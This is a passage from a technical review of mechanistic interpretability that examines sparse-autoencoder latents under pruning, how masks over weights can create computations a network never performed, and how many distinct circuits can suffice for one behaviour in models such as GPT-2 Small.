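| Model and pruning | Perplexity, dense and pruned | Rarest fifth that survived | Most frequent fifth that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 30% | 17.7 and 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
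| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 50% | 17.7 and 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude 50% | 17.7 and 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude 30% | 64.2 and 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 30% | 64.2 and 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 50% | 64.2 and 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |

Only the first of these pruned models nearly matches its dense version. Gemma 2 2B with Wanda at 30% had a similar proportional increase, from 410 to 489, but 410 is implausibly high for an unpruned model, which Borobia and colleagues attribute to the short passages they used. Most of the other pruned models were not sufficient to predict text usefully. Gemma 3 was close to useless as a language model after Wanda removed half of its weights, yet 65% of its rarest latents counted as survivors.

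One pruning method could preserve more latents than another and still hurt performance more. In Gemma 3 at 30% sparsity, Wanda preserved 66.9% of latents, compared with 52.1% for magnitude pruning, but raised perplexity more.

Comparing the autoencoders gives another reason to doubt the survival rates. Borobia and colleagues trained several for each model from different random seeds, and two trained on the same model matched on only 1.1% to 3.9% of their latents. An autoencoder trained on a dense model and one trained on its pruned version matched on as many as 83.9%. If the latents mainly reflected the model's features, two autoencoders for the same model should match at least as well as two for different models.

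Borobia and colleagues take the gap between these figures as confirmation that they were measuring pruning and not noise. The gap more likely arose because the matched autoencoders shared their starting weights. Borobia and colleagues use seed 0 as the reference for all comparisons between dense and pruned models. They do not say whether this gave both autoencoders the same starting weights, but something other than the model must have made their latents so similar.

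The features a sparse autoencoder learns are known to depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the latents in a large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B recurred when it was trained with another seed. The problem was worse for TopK autoencoders, the type Borobia and colleagues used, which keep a fixed number of latents active for each input.

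Shared starting weights would inflate survival most for the rarest latents. In a TopK autoencoder, an input changes a latent's direction only if the latent is active for it. With 2,048 inputs per training step, a latent that fires on one input in 100,000 is updated in about one step out of fifty, while one that fires on one input in a hundred is updated in practically every step. The rare latent can therefore end training close to where it started. Suppose its final direction in each autoencoder has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the shared starting direction, and the two have drifted from it in unrelated ways. Their similarity to each other is then 0.85², or about 0.72, which passes the threshold of 0.7 regardless of what the two models have in common.

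Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that an autoencoder's error levels off early in training, while its directions are still near their random starting values. When they forced the directions to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to those values, the autoencoders did almost as well on standard tests as unrestricted ones. For example, one type explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% without the restriction.

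Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four autoencoder types recovered 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four recovered mainly the most frequent features. A rare latent is therefore less likely than a frequent one to correspond to a real feature of the model, so its survival after pruning is harder to interpret.

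Shared starting weights would not explain why survival fell as pruning increased, so the results probably show that pruning changed the activations. The survival rates for frequent latents are more informative, since those latents had more opportunity to move away from their starting directions. An obvious check is to give the dense and pruned models' autoencoders different seeds, then compare their match rate with that of two dense-model autoencoders that also have different seeds. However, a baseline below 4% would leave little room to detect a decline. It may be better to compare only latents that recur across seeds, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) collects into a single autoencoder.

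Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving latents mattered most to the model's output. They set each of the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched latents to zero in turn and measured the change in the predicted next token. The average changes for the two groups were 0.695 and 0.696 in the dense Gemma 3, and differed by no more than 1.2% in any model. The researchers conclude that survival does not predict causal importance.

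The procedure may be too insensitive to support this. It replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus one latent, and compares the resulting output with the original. The reconstruction for Gemma 3 misses about 37% of the variance before any latent is removed, and that error affects both groups equally. Only 64 of the 9,216 latents are active for any one token, so removing one should usually change very little. Most of the 0.695 probably comes from reconstruction error, which would hide any difference between the groups. Using the full reconstruction's output as the baseline, instead of the original output, would remove this error. As it stands, the experiment gives no evidence of a link between survival and causal importance, but it doesn't rule one out.

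### One autoencoder for both models

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, avoid the problem of seeds by applying published autoencoders for dense language models, unchanged, to pruned versions of the same models. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 2B with half of its weights removed and no retraining.

They argue that the damage depends on how far pruning moves a layer's activations, and not simply on how much weight it removes. If ΔW is the change in the layer's weights, vᵢ is a direction in its input, and λᵢ is the average squared size of the input along that direction, the expected squared movement is

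ε² = Σ λᵢ ‖ΔW vᵢ‖²

Removing a weight therefore matters more when the weight acts on a direction where the input is large. Magnitude pruning does not use the λᵢ, Wanda uses each input's size separately, and SparseGPT also uses the correlations between inputs. The upper limit on the autoencoder's error on the pruned model rises with ε².

The results for the middle third of the layers, where the damage was usually greatest, were as follows:

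| Test (higher is better) | Dense | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output preserved by the reconstruction | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Variance explained | 0.876 | 0.778 | 0.851 | 0.828 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Affecting only the intended class | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

The last two rows test interventions. The first test ablates the latents for a misleading cue, such as gender in a task about professions, and measures whether the cue loses its influence. The second ablates the latents for one class and checks whether the other classes are unaffected. After magnitude pruning, these scores fell by 57% and 79%, while the score for preserving the output fell by less than 3%. An autoencoder can therefore still reconstruct a pruned model's activations well even when its latents have become much less useful for controlling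 the model's behaviour.

The formula does not explain why the middle layers were damaged most, since their own missing weights caused the least movement. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to damage accumulated from earlier layers. The pruned models were also not clearly sufficient. Their perplexity was 212 with Wanda and 141 with SparseGPT. The smaller unpruned Llama scored 17.7 in Borobia and colleagues' tests, although the figures are not strictly comparable.

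Using one autoencoder for both models can make a feature appear damaged when it has only moved, because the old latent may miss a property that the pruned model represents along a slightly different direction. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports that autoencoders from the original model do only slightly worse on the compressed model than newly trained ones, which suggests that such shifts are often small.

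But good reconstruction is weak evidence that a pruned model still uses its features as before. Borobia and colleagues also applied a published autoencoder to Gemma 3. The autoencoder left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the dense model and only 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights, even though this pruning raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020.

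## When masking produces a computation the network did not perform

A mask deletes some of a network's weights and leaves the others unchanged, but choosing which weights to delete is a way of training the network. A search for a small circuit can therefore build a new solution from the network's parts and miss the one the network uses.

### Training by deletion

Many of the weights that magnitude pruning removes were moving towards zero during training, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction. To test whether this matters, Zhou and colleagues froze the pruned weights at their starting values instead, and at most pruning levels the subnetworks did worse than when those weights were set to zero. The disadvantage disappeared when they zeroed only the pruned weights that had moved towards zero and froze the other pruned weights at their starting values.

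If masking is a form of training, a mask should improve a network that has had no other training. An untrained network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right by chance. A magnitude mask taken from a trained copy raised this to almost 40%, and a mask that also favoured weights whose signs had stayed the same raised it to about 80%. Zhou and colleagues then froze the random weights and trained only the mask, by gradient descent:

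| Network and task | Mask from a trained copy | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Conv-2, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Conv-4, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| Conv-6, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Rescaling enlarges the remaining weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones. With rescaling, a network with random weights and a good mask scored within about four percentage points of a fully trained one.

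Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. Their algorithm gives every weight a score and uses only the highest-scoring share of each layer. For a weight w from unit u to unit v, each step changes the score s as follows:

s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · Z · w

Here L is the loss, I is the total input to v, Z is the activation of u and α sets the size of the step. Ordinary gradient descent would change the weight itself by −α · (∂L/∂I) · Z. The mask search changes the score by that same amount multiplied by the weight, which stays fixed. Deleted weights also receive score updates, so they can return.

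In a random Wide ResNet-50, this search found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights with 73.3% accuracy. A trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, has the same accuracy, while a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%. Within each layer, these random weights all had the same magnitude and differed only in sign. With normally distributed weights, accuracy was 68.0%.

The effect also occurs in translation models. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) used a single layer of random weights for every layer of a translation model, with a different mask for each layer. With pretrained word embeddings, the model reached 98% of a trained transformer's score on one benchmark and 92% on another.

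### Why a suitable mask exists

Ramanujan and colleagues give an informal explanation based on counting. If each subnetwork has a chance q of being good enough, and there are S subnetworks, the chance that none is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S. With q at one in a million and ten million subnetworks, this is about 1 in 22,000. The calculation treats subnetworks as independent, but they are not, because they share weights. Their masks worked best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range where the number of possible masks is also largest. For example, there are 184,756 ways to keep ten weights out of twenty, but only 190 ways to keep two.

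*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for any target network with bounded weights and units that replace negative totals with zero, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork that approximates the target on every input of limited size. The random network had to be very wide because the proof relied on finding individual random weights close to the ones needed.

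Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced the required width by adding several random weights together. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and four hidden units offer the random weights 0.62, −0.25, 0.81 and −0.44. The closest single weight, 0.62, is off by 0.25. But the first pair gives

0.62 − 0.25 = 0.37

and the second pair gives

0.81 − 0.44 = 0.37

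Four numbers have 16 subsets, and twenty numbers have over a million, so the possible sums soon cover the range densely. We would need to draw about a thousand random numbers between −1 and 1 to find one within 0.001 of a target. If we can sum subsets of the draws, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, so halving the permitted error adds a fixed number of draws instead of doubling them.

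In the full construction, a group of random hidden units replaces each target weight, so the random network has twice as many layers as the target. Half of each group handles positive inputs and the other half handles negative ones. To approximate a target of width d and depth l within error ε, the random network needs a width of roughly d · log(dl/ε). Pensia and colleagues also prove that no construction can do much better for two-layer networks. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020) independently reached a similar logarithmic result in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*.

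The theorem covers every target network of a given size at once. The same random network contains one subnetwork that approximates a network that labels digits correctly, and another that approximates a network that labels every digit incorrectly. Finding either subnetwork tells us something about the search, but almost nothing about the random network, which does neither task. In the example, the weights add up to 0.74, so without a mask the four units multiply their input by 0.74. With either mask, they multiply it by 0.37, a computation the unmasked units did not perform.

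These results do not transfer directly to circuit discovery. Most circuit searches remove whole nodes or the edges between them, and Malach and colleagues prove that removing whole units from a random network is much weaker than removing weights. In a network with one hidden layer, removing units is equivalent to training only the output weights. Finding the best mask is also computationally hard in general, so a good mask may exist that no practical search finds. But a trained network is a much better starting point than a random one, because some of its nodes already respond to useful properties and a search only has to connect them in a new way.

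### Circuits the model did not use

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, published in February 2026, Drori looked for this problem in transformers trained with most of their weights at zero. He trained small two-layer models on simple stories, then extracted circuits with a version of Gao and colleagues' pruning method, which learns a mask over nodes. In one task, the model has to match a pronoun to a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he".

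Drori first changed the correct answers to nonsense, so that the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of about 95%. A circuit for the real task needed about ten nodes for similar performance, so size helps somewhat to tell the two apart, but 30 nodes is still small. The model already distinguishes male names from female ones, so the search may have found a real feature and connected it to the output in a way the model does not.

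A second circuit, for the real pronoun task, omitted a step the model relies on, which is locating the name. An attention head uses queries and keys to set how much it reads from each token, and values to set what it copies. In the full model, the relevant head read mainly from the name. The circuit contained no query or key nodes, so its head read equally from every token. It still worked because its only value nodes were strongly active on names and barely active elsewhere. Reading equally from an eight-token prompt would reduce the name's signal to an eighth of its strength, but LayerNorm can amplify a weak signal once competing signals are removed. Someone who studied this circuit would conclude that locating the name is unnecessary for the model.

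Nodes also changed their roles, even though their weights stayed the same. This can happen because a node's activation depends on the nodes it reads from. Suppose a node adds up three inputs:

| Input | Male name | Female name |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |
| Total with only the second input | 0 | −1 |

Drori found a node that is active on male names in the full model but negatively active on female names after masking. This change is mild because the difference between male and female names is the same before and after masking. Two other nodes changed more seriously. In the circuit, one indicated the gender of the first name, but in the full model its activation at the end of the prompt did not depend on that name. The other separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

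The last test used prompts with two names, such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", where the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. Drori pruned only on prompts where the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. That rule gives the wrong answer when both names have the same gender. The full model got 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender prompts right, so it cannot have been relying on that rule.

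Drori ran the search 100 times with different starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs met the loss target. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. Adding such prompts to the pruning set would fix this failure, but Drori could identify that fix only because he knew which wrong rule to look for. He also cautions that all the runs for a model used the same tuned search settings, which may have been unlucky.

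Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that researchers should not judge circuits only by their size and task loss. He leaves open whether sparse training is a good way to make models interpretable. To settle that, he suggests finding a measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

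Drori's results apply most directly to zero ablation. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, and a commenter on Drori's post reports that in their own experiments, mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits than zero ablation, the reverse of what Drori found. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful. They also fitted a scale and a shift to each circuit's final outputs because the circuits were often badly calibrated, and said it was unclear whether this was justified in general.

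Another commenter compares the search to looking through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one works as a screw. The commenter argues that finding one would not prove that we can learn nothing about an ordinary screw's purpose from its shape. This is a fair reply to the claim that masks over random weights discredit all circuits, but a researcher who finds a working circuit still needs a way to tell whether the network was already using it.

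### Random networks and simpler masks

One way is to run the same search on a network that cannot contain the computation. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, did this for BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Their method, subnetwork probing, tests for a linguistic ability by learning a mask over the model's frozen weights along with a new output layer. They compared it with the usual kind of probe, a small network added on top of the unmasked model. As controls, they repeated both searches after replacing the weights of BERT's encoder with random ones, and again after replacing its word embeddings too:

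| Task and method | Trained BERT | Random encoder | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech, mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Labelling parts of speech, added network | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing sentences, mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing sentences, added network | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Finding names, mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Finding names, added network | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

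The scores in the first column should be read against the controls. For parts of speech, the score of 93.4 is only 5.9 points above the 87.5 from a mask over a random encoder, since many words can be labelled without looking at their context. For parsing, the gap is more than 30 points, which is good evidence that the trained encoder contributes something. Cao and colleagues also conclude that masks are less able than added networks to learn a task on their own, but the table clearly supports this only for finding names in a fully random model.

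The locations of the remaining weights are further evidence. These weights were spread evenly across the layers of the random encoder but concentrated in particular layers of the trained one. In the trained encoder, those for parts of speech came earliest and those for names latest, which matches the order earlier researchers had found by another method.

A random-network baseline can rule out that the mask search alone produced the ability, but it doesn't show that the model uses the ability in normal operation. BERT was not trained to label parts of speech, so a good mask may show only that its weights are useful for doing so. Cao and colleagues mention earlier work in which a learned mask allowed a network trained on ImageNet to perform new tasks. A nonsense task such as Drori's is a stricter control here because it uses the same trained network and a behaviour that the network certainly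 lacks.

Cao and colleagues also limited how much a mask could learn, by making one entry control many weights. The part of BERT they masked has 72 matrices with 768 rows and 768 columns. A separate entry for every weight takes about 42.5 million bits, one for every unit takes 55,296, and one for every matrix takes 72. Masks of only 72 bits still scored well on parts of speech and parsing, whereas the added network's accuracy collapsed at around 20,000 bits. (These counts leave out the output layer, which both methods train.)

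If 72 yes-or-no choices are enough, the mask cannot have encoded a complicated parsing procedure, so most of the procedure must come from the trained weights or the output layer. But when the task is simple, limiting the mask's complexity does little to stop it from encoding the solution. In a network with 10,000 nodes, specifying a circuit of 10 nodes takes about 111 bits, and specifying one of 30 takes about 291. Drori's prompts used ten names, and sorting ten names by gender takes only ten bits. The choice of even a very small circuit therefore involves enough bits to encode a rule that the model doesn't follow.

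### Changing the target or the replacements

Another remedy is to reward a circuit for matching the full network's decisions instead of the correct answers, as Zhang did for image classifiers. This would rule out the nonsense task, because the full model does not predict "is" after a male name. But it would not reliably separate the two pronoun rules, because both rules usually agree with the model on opposite-gender prompts.

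The values that replace the pruned components also matter. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues that pruning with zero or mean ablation "might simply learn a new solution", as happens with masks over random weights. It recommends resampling from a corrupted prompt instead, so that the circuit has to overcome misleading information about the answer.

Gao and colleagues prefer mean ablation, partly because using activations from a corrupted prompt hides any computation that prompt shares with the original. They also argue that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That argument is weak here because a search over masks selects for the rare combinations that help, rather than sampling ablations at random. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) adds that how far a mask pushes a model from its normal activations depends on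 which subset it keeps, but not on whether that subset is the circuit.

No single kind of replacement is safe. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), some circuits found with corrupted prompts scored 0.00 under mean ablation, while another still scored 0.92. Gao and colleagues also consider causal scrubbing, in which a removed node may take any value it has on ordinary text. In their early experiments, this condition was much harder for circuits to meet than mean ablation. A circuit that works under several kinds of replacement is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one, though it may still compute the answer differently from the full network.

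Researchers can also remove the circuit and keep everything else. Gao and colleagues found that this severely damaged their models' performance. *Circuit Condensation* adds a control, in models whose further training had concentrated a behaviour in fewer edges. For indirect object identification, cutting the circuit reduced median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. This rules out a circuit made of parts the model does not use. It does not show that the circuit's parts play the same role in the circuit as in the full model, so nodes like the ones that changed roles in Drori's circuits could pass this test.

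### Restoring deleted parts

Removing everything outside a circuit at once can hide important parts whose effects cancel, as in the toy network of Hadad and colleagues. If the parts outside a circuit are irrelevant, restoring any of them should not change the answer.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built this requirement into their method. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into about 10,000 simple pieces, which add up approximately to the original weights. Each piece has an importance g between 0 and 1 for a given input, and its mask value is

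m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is also between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays. Ordinary ablation sets r to 0 for all the others. A stochastic test draws each r at random, while an adversarial test uses gradient ascent to find the values of r that do the most damage.

For the prompt "The princess lost her crown", ordinary masking found six pieces that were enough to predict "her". They also worked for "The lady lost her crown", so a test on a similar prompt would not have raised suspicion. But under adversarial ablation, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A 14-piece circuit found with stochastic masks did no better. A search that used both stochastic and adversarial masks kept 150 pieces.

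On another prompt, ordinary masking fails to show that the model depends on certain attention pieces in its second layer. The model has to close an angle bracket, and it gives the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing those pieces from the full model reduces this to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues also removed them from a pruned circuit. With everything outside the circuit turned off, the probability stayed at about 1, as if the pieces were irrelevant. With adversarial ablation, it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

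The subset-sum example shows why this test works against solutions created by masking. A mask that keeps 0.62 and −0.25 gives the required 0.37. Restoring 0.81 changes the total to 1.18, and restoring both deleted weights gives 0.74, the total for the unmasked units. Because the test allows everything to be restored, a circuit can pass only if the full network also gives the required answer, which rules out Drori's nonsense circuit.

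The result depends on how strong the search for damaging ablations is. Bushnaq and colleagues used only four steps of gradient ascent to test individual circuits. For their decomposition as a whole, divergence from the original model rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. They do not regard complete robustness as desirable. A commenter on Drori's post gives one reason, which is that a search with enough freedom can combine small, random effects into a large error and break even a faithful circuit. The commenter's group limits this by using the same ablation pattern for every input in a batch. A circuit's failure is therefore strong evidence against it if the adversarial test was weak, but not if the test was very strong.

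Adversarial ablation also cannot reveal that a circuit omits a backup. In the A OR B network described earlier, the circuits {A} and {B} both pass, since each produces the correct output with or without the other node.

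## How many different subnetworks suffice for one behaviour

A minimal subnetwork is a weaker guide to a network's features if the network contains more than one. Early evidence of multiple sufficient subnetworks came from research on lottery tickets. In *How Many Winning Tickets Are There in One DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) searched repeatedly from the same starting weights and found several winning tickets, each sufficient after retraining. The tickets were not the same subnetwork with its units reordered, and they shared no more weights than chance would predict.

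Researchers usually measure overlap by dividing the number of parts that two subnetworks share by the number that appear in either. Two random subnetworks that each keep 10% of the weights share about 1% of all the weights, and about 19% are in at least one of them, so their overlap is about 5%. Because sparse subnetworks tend to overlap little anyway, a low overlap is informative only when compared with chance.

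When Grosse and Backes reduced the randomness in training, the overlap rose above chance, even between tickets for different tasks. So shared weights don't necessarily indicate shared features. The weights may have survived pruning because of their starting values, for example if they began large.

### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit with everything else deleted, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on all the test data. The full network is one of the 85 and contains all the others, so fewer than 85 are minimal.

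They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every unit a logic gate that fitted its activations. Often more than one gate fits a unit. In the six-weight network from the first section, h₁ is the number of inputs that are on (0, 1 or 2). If we count values above 0.5 as "true", h₁ computes OR, and if we count only values above 1.5, it computes AND. Only OR fits the rest of that circuit, because with AND both hidden units would be "false" whether no input or one input was on, and the output has to distinguish those cases. Larger circuits allow more interpretations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total.

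As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are lower limits, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates, plausibly because a network with more to do has less spare capacity for alternatives. Language models learn far more tasks but also have far more units, so the toy results do not show whether they would have more or fewer interpretations. The toy behaviour was also very simple, with only four combinations of inputs to get right.

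### Two circuits with 4% overlap

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 Small. They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who classified AND and OR gates. Their main task was indirect object identification, as in the earlier sentence about Juana and Kristi. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

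Their search learns a mask over edges, much as Edge Pruning does, but it uses zero ablation . After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

L = L_fidelity + λₛ L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λₒ L_overlap

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e of the first circuit

Here |E| is the number of edges in the network, lₑ is an edge's learned score, and σ again maps that score to a value between 0 and 1. The other terms reward correct answers, a small circuit, and a network that fails when the circuit is removed.

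The search produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 of the network's roughly 32,500 edges. Both chose the right name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmark tasks, Chen and colleagues found pairs of circuits with at least 91% accuracy and overlaps between 5% and 11%.

They describe these overlaps as close to chance, but the first pair of circuits shared twice as many edges as two random circuits of the same sizes would, even though the search penalised shared edges. The random circuits would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%.

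With the first circuit removed, the network chose the right name only 46% of the time, although 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. Chen and colleagues count this in the first circuit's favour, since it shows that the network depends on that circuit. It also shows that the two circuits are not independent routes to the answer, because the second could not replace the first. Either the 96 edges they share are essential, or the rest of the network interferes once the first circuit is gone.

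The next experiment suggests that the shared edges matter. The circuits from 20 searches used 7,382 different edges in total, and only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. Chen and colleagues take the shrinking intersection as evidence against a common core. However, 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The 11 edges alone were also enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time, so circuits that share few edges can still overlap heavily in function.

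### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues cut the 11 edges to three that still gave 86.7% accuracy. These edges form a single path from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of a late attention head, and then to the output.

Like the head in Drori's pronoun circuit, this one has no query or key edges and reads evenly from every token. In a sentence where Kristi appears twice and Juana once, it reads "Kristi" twice. It can therefore favour the right answer, Juana, by lowering each name's probability in proportion to how often the name appears. Earlier researchers had found that this head suppresses names it reads, so the circuit probably works this way. The full model relies mainly on other heads, which locate the right name and raise its probability, so the three-edge circuit is probably another simple solution that masking created.

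Removing any one of the three edges from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. The edges form a chain, so removing any one breaks it, and the network can evidently do the task without the chain. But removing any two edges reduced accuracy to about 31%, which is harder to explain. Guessing would give 50%, so the damaged network must have chosen the wrong name more often than the right one. The unnatural states that zero ablation can create may be partly responsible.

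When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges, their search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. It succeeded only after they separated prompts where the right answer is the first name from those where it is the second. They conclude that the three edges seem essential only when the two kinds of prompt are treated as one task. But a circuit can solve either kind alone by always choosing the name in the same position, without working out who gave what to whom. The alternative circuits may therefore perform an easier task, so the full task may still require the three edges.

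### How the search affects the count

Small changes in procedure can also produce different circuits. Chen and colleagues reran ACDC, testing the attention heads in each layer in different orders. With resampling, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 of the 608 edges found in at least one circuit were in all of them. With zero ablation and the same threshold, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and 302 of the 6,951 found in at least one were in all of them.

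How much the circuits overlap also depends on what they have to reproduce. Edge Pruning usually looks for a circuit that matches the model's whole output distribution, and with that target the circuits from different random seeds shared 226 of 787 edges. When the circuits only had to produce the right name, they shared 35 of 644. More circuits can meet a looser requirement, and choosing between two names is a very loose requirement.

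Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect duplicates, which resembles the subset-sum argument for masks over random weights. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to each of the model's outputs, so that a circuit's effect is the sum over its edges. Suppose there are E edges, a circuit keeps s of them, no edge adds more than B to any output, and we measure D outputs to a precision of δ. The number of circuits is "E choose s", while the number of distinguishable results is at most about

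(2sB/δ + 1)ᴰ

If there are more circuits than results, at least two circuits must give the same result. With enough extra circuits, some two that give the same result must also have little overlap.

For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 edges from 100. If B is 1 and δ is 0.1, each output has 201 distinguishable values. Five outputs then have about 330 billion possible combinations, so some circuits must share a combination. Six outputs have about 66 trillion, which is enough for every circuit to have its own. Each additional test prompt adds outputs, so duplicates become less certain.

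The counting step also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and both could be wrong. To connect them to the full model, the proof assumes that pruning changes the outputs too little to alter any answer. It also assumes that the edges' effects add up linearly, which is doubtful when 97% of the edges are missing. The theorem makes duplicates plausible in large networks, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them is experimental.

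### Every subset of twelve neurons

If a group of parts is small enough, researchers can test every subset instead of relying on a search. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for groups of 12 neurons, the units inside an MLP. Each group has 2¹², or 4,096, subsets.

Yavuz started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". To find out how many neurons such a change requires, Yavuz used smaller models and questions that combine two facts. One was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the answer is Scar and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, in this case who the main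 character is. The answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred the intermediate step to the right answer.

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flipped a question | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

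Twelve randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. The last column counts the questions for which two non-overlapping subsets could each flip the answer. These subsets are sufficient to change an answer, but that doesn't mean they are sufficient to produce the right one.

Yavuz found non-overlapping subsets more often when the model was less confident, as measured by the margin between its scores for the right answer and the intermediate step. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data and calls the finding exploratory, but simple arithmetic would predict it. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and two separate groups of five fit into 12. If the margin is 4, it takes nine neurons, and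 any two groups of nine share at least six. The number of alternatives therefore depends partly on how hard the answer is to change, even when the neurons have the same roles.

Part of the effect came from disruption, since replacing the same neurons' activations with those from an unrelated question typically removed between 85% and 92% of the margin. Two separate subsets may therefore be two ways of disturbing the right answer rather than two places where the model represents Simba.

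An earlier experiment in the same paper is a clearer reason for caution about features. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the capital of a country from two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced its margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The combined effect of the selected neurons was close to the sum of their individual effects, and it was similar on rephrased and new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons are a causal group for answering questions about capitals.

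Yet when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% at most. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. Zero ablation had removed a nearly constant signal that the model needs to answer, and Yavuz found no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular capital.

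The same distinction may help explain why Chen and colleagues' ACDC circuits were six times larger with zero ablation. Under zero ablation, a circuit has to supply every constant the model relies on, whereas resampling provides them automatically. If many edges can supply these constants, the circuits will also vary more.

### Backup components

Alternative parts do not always work at the same time. As Chen and colleagues recount, Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-2 Small has backup heads for the name task. These heads do little until researchers ablate the heads that normally supply the name, then take over. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between layers and named it the hydra effect.

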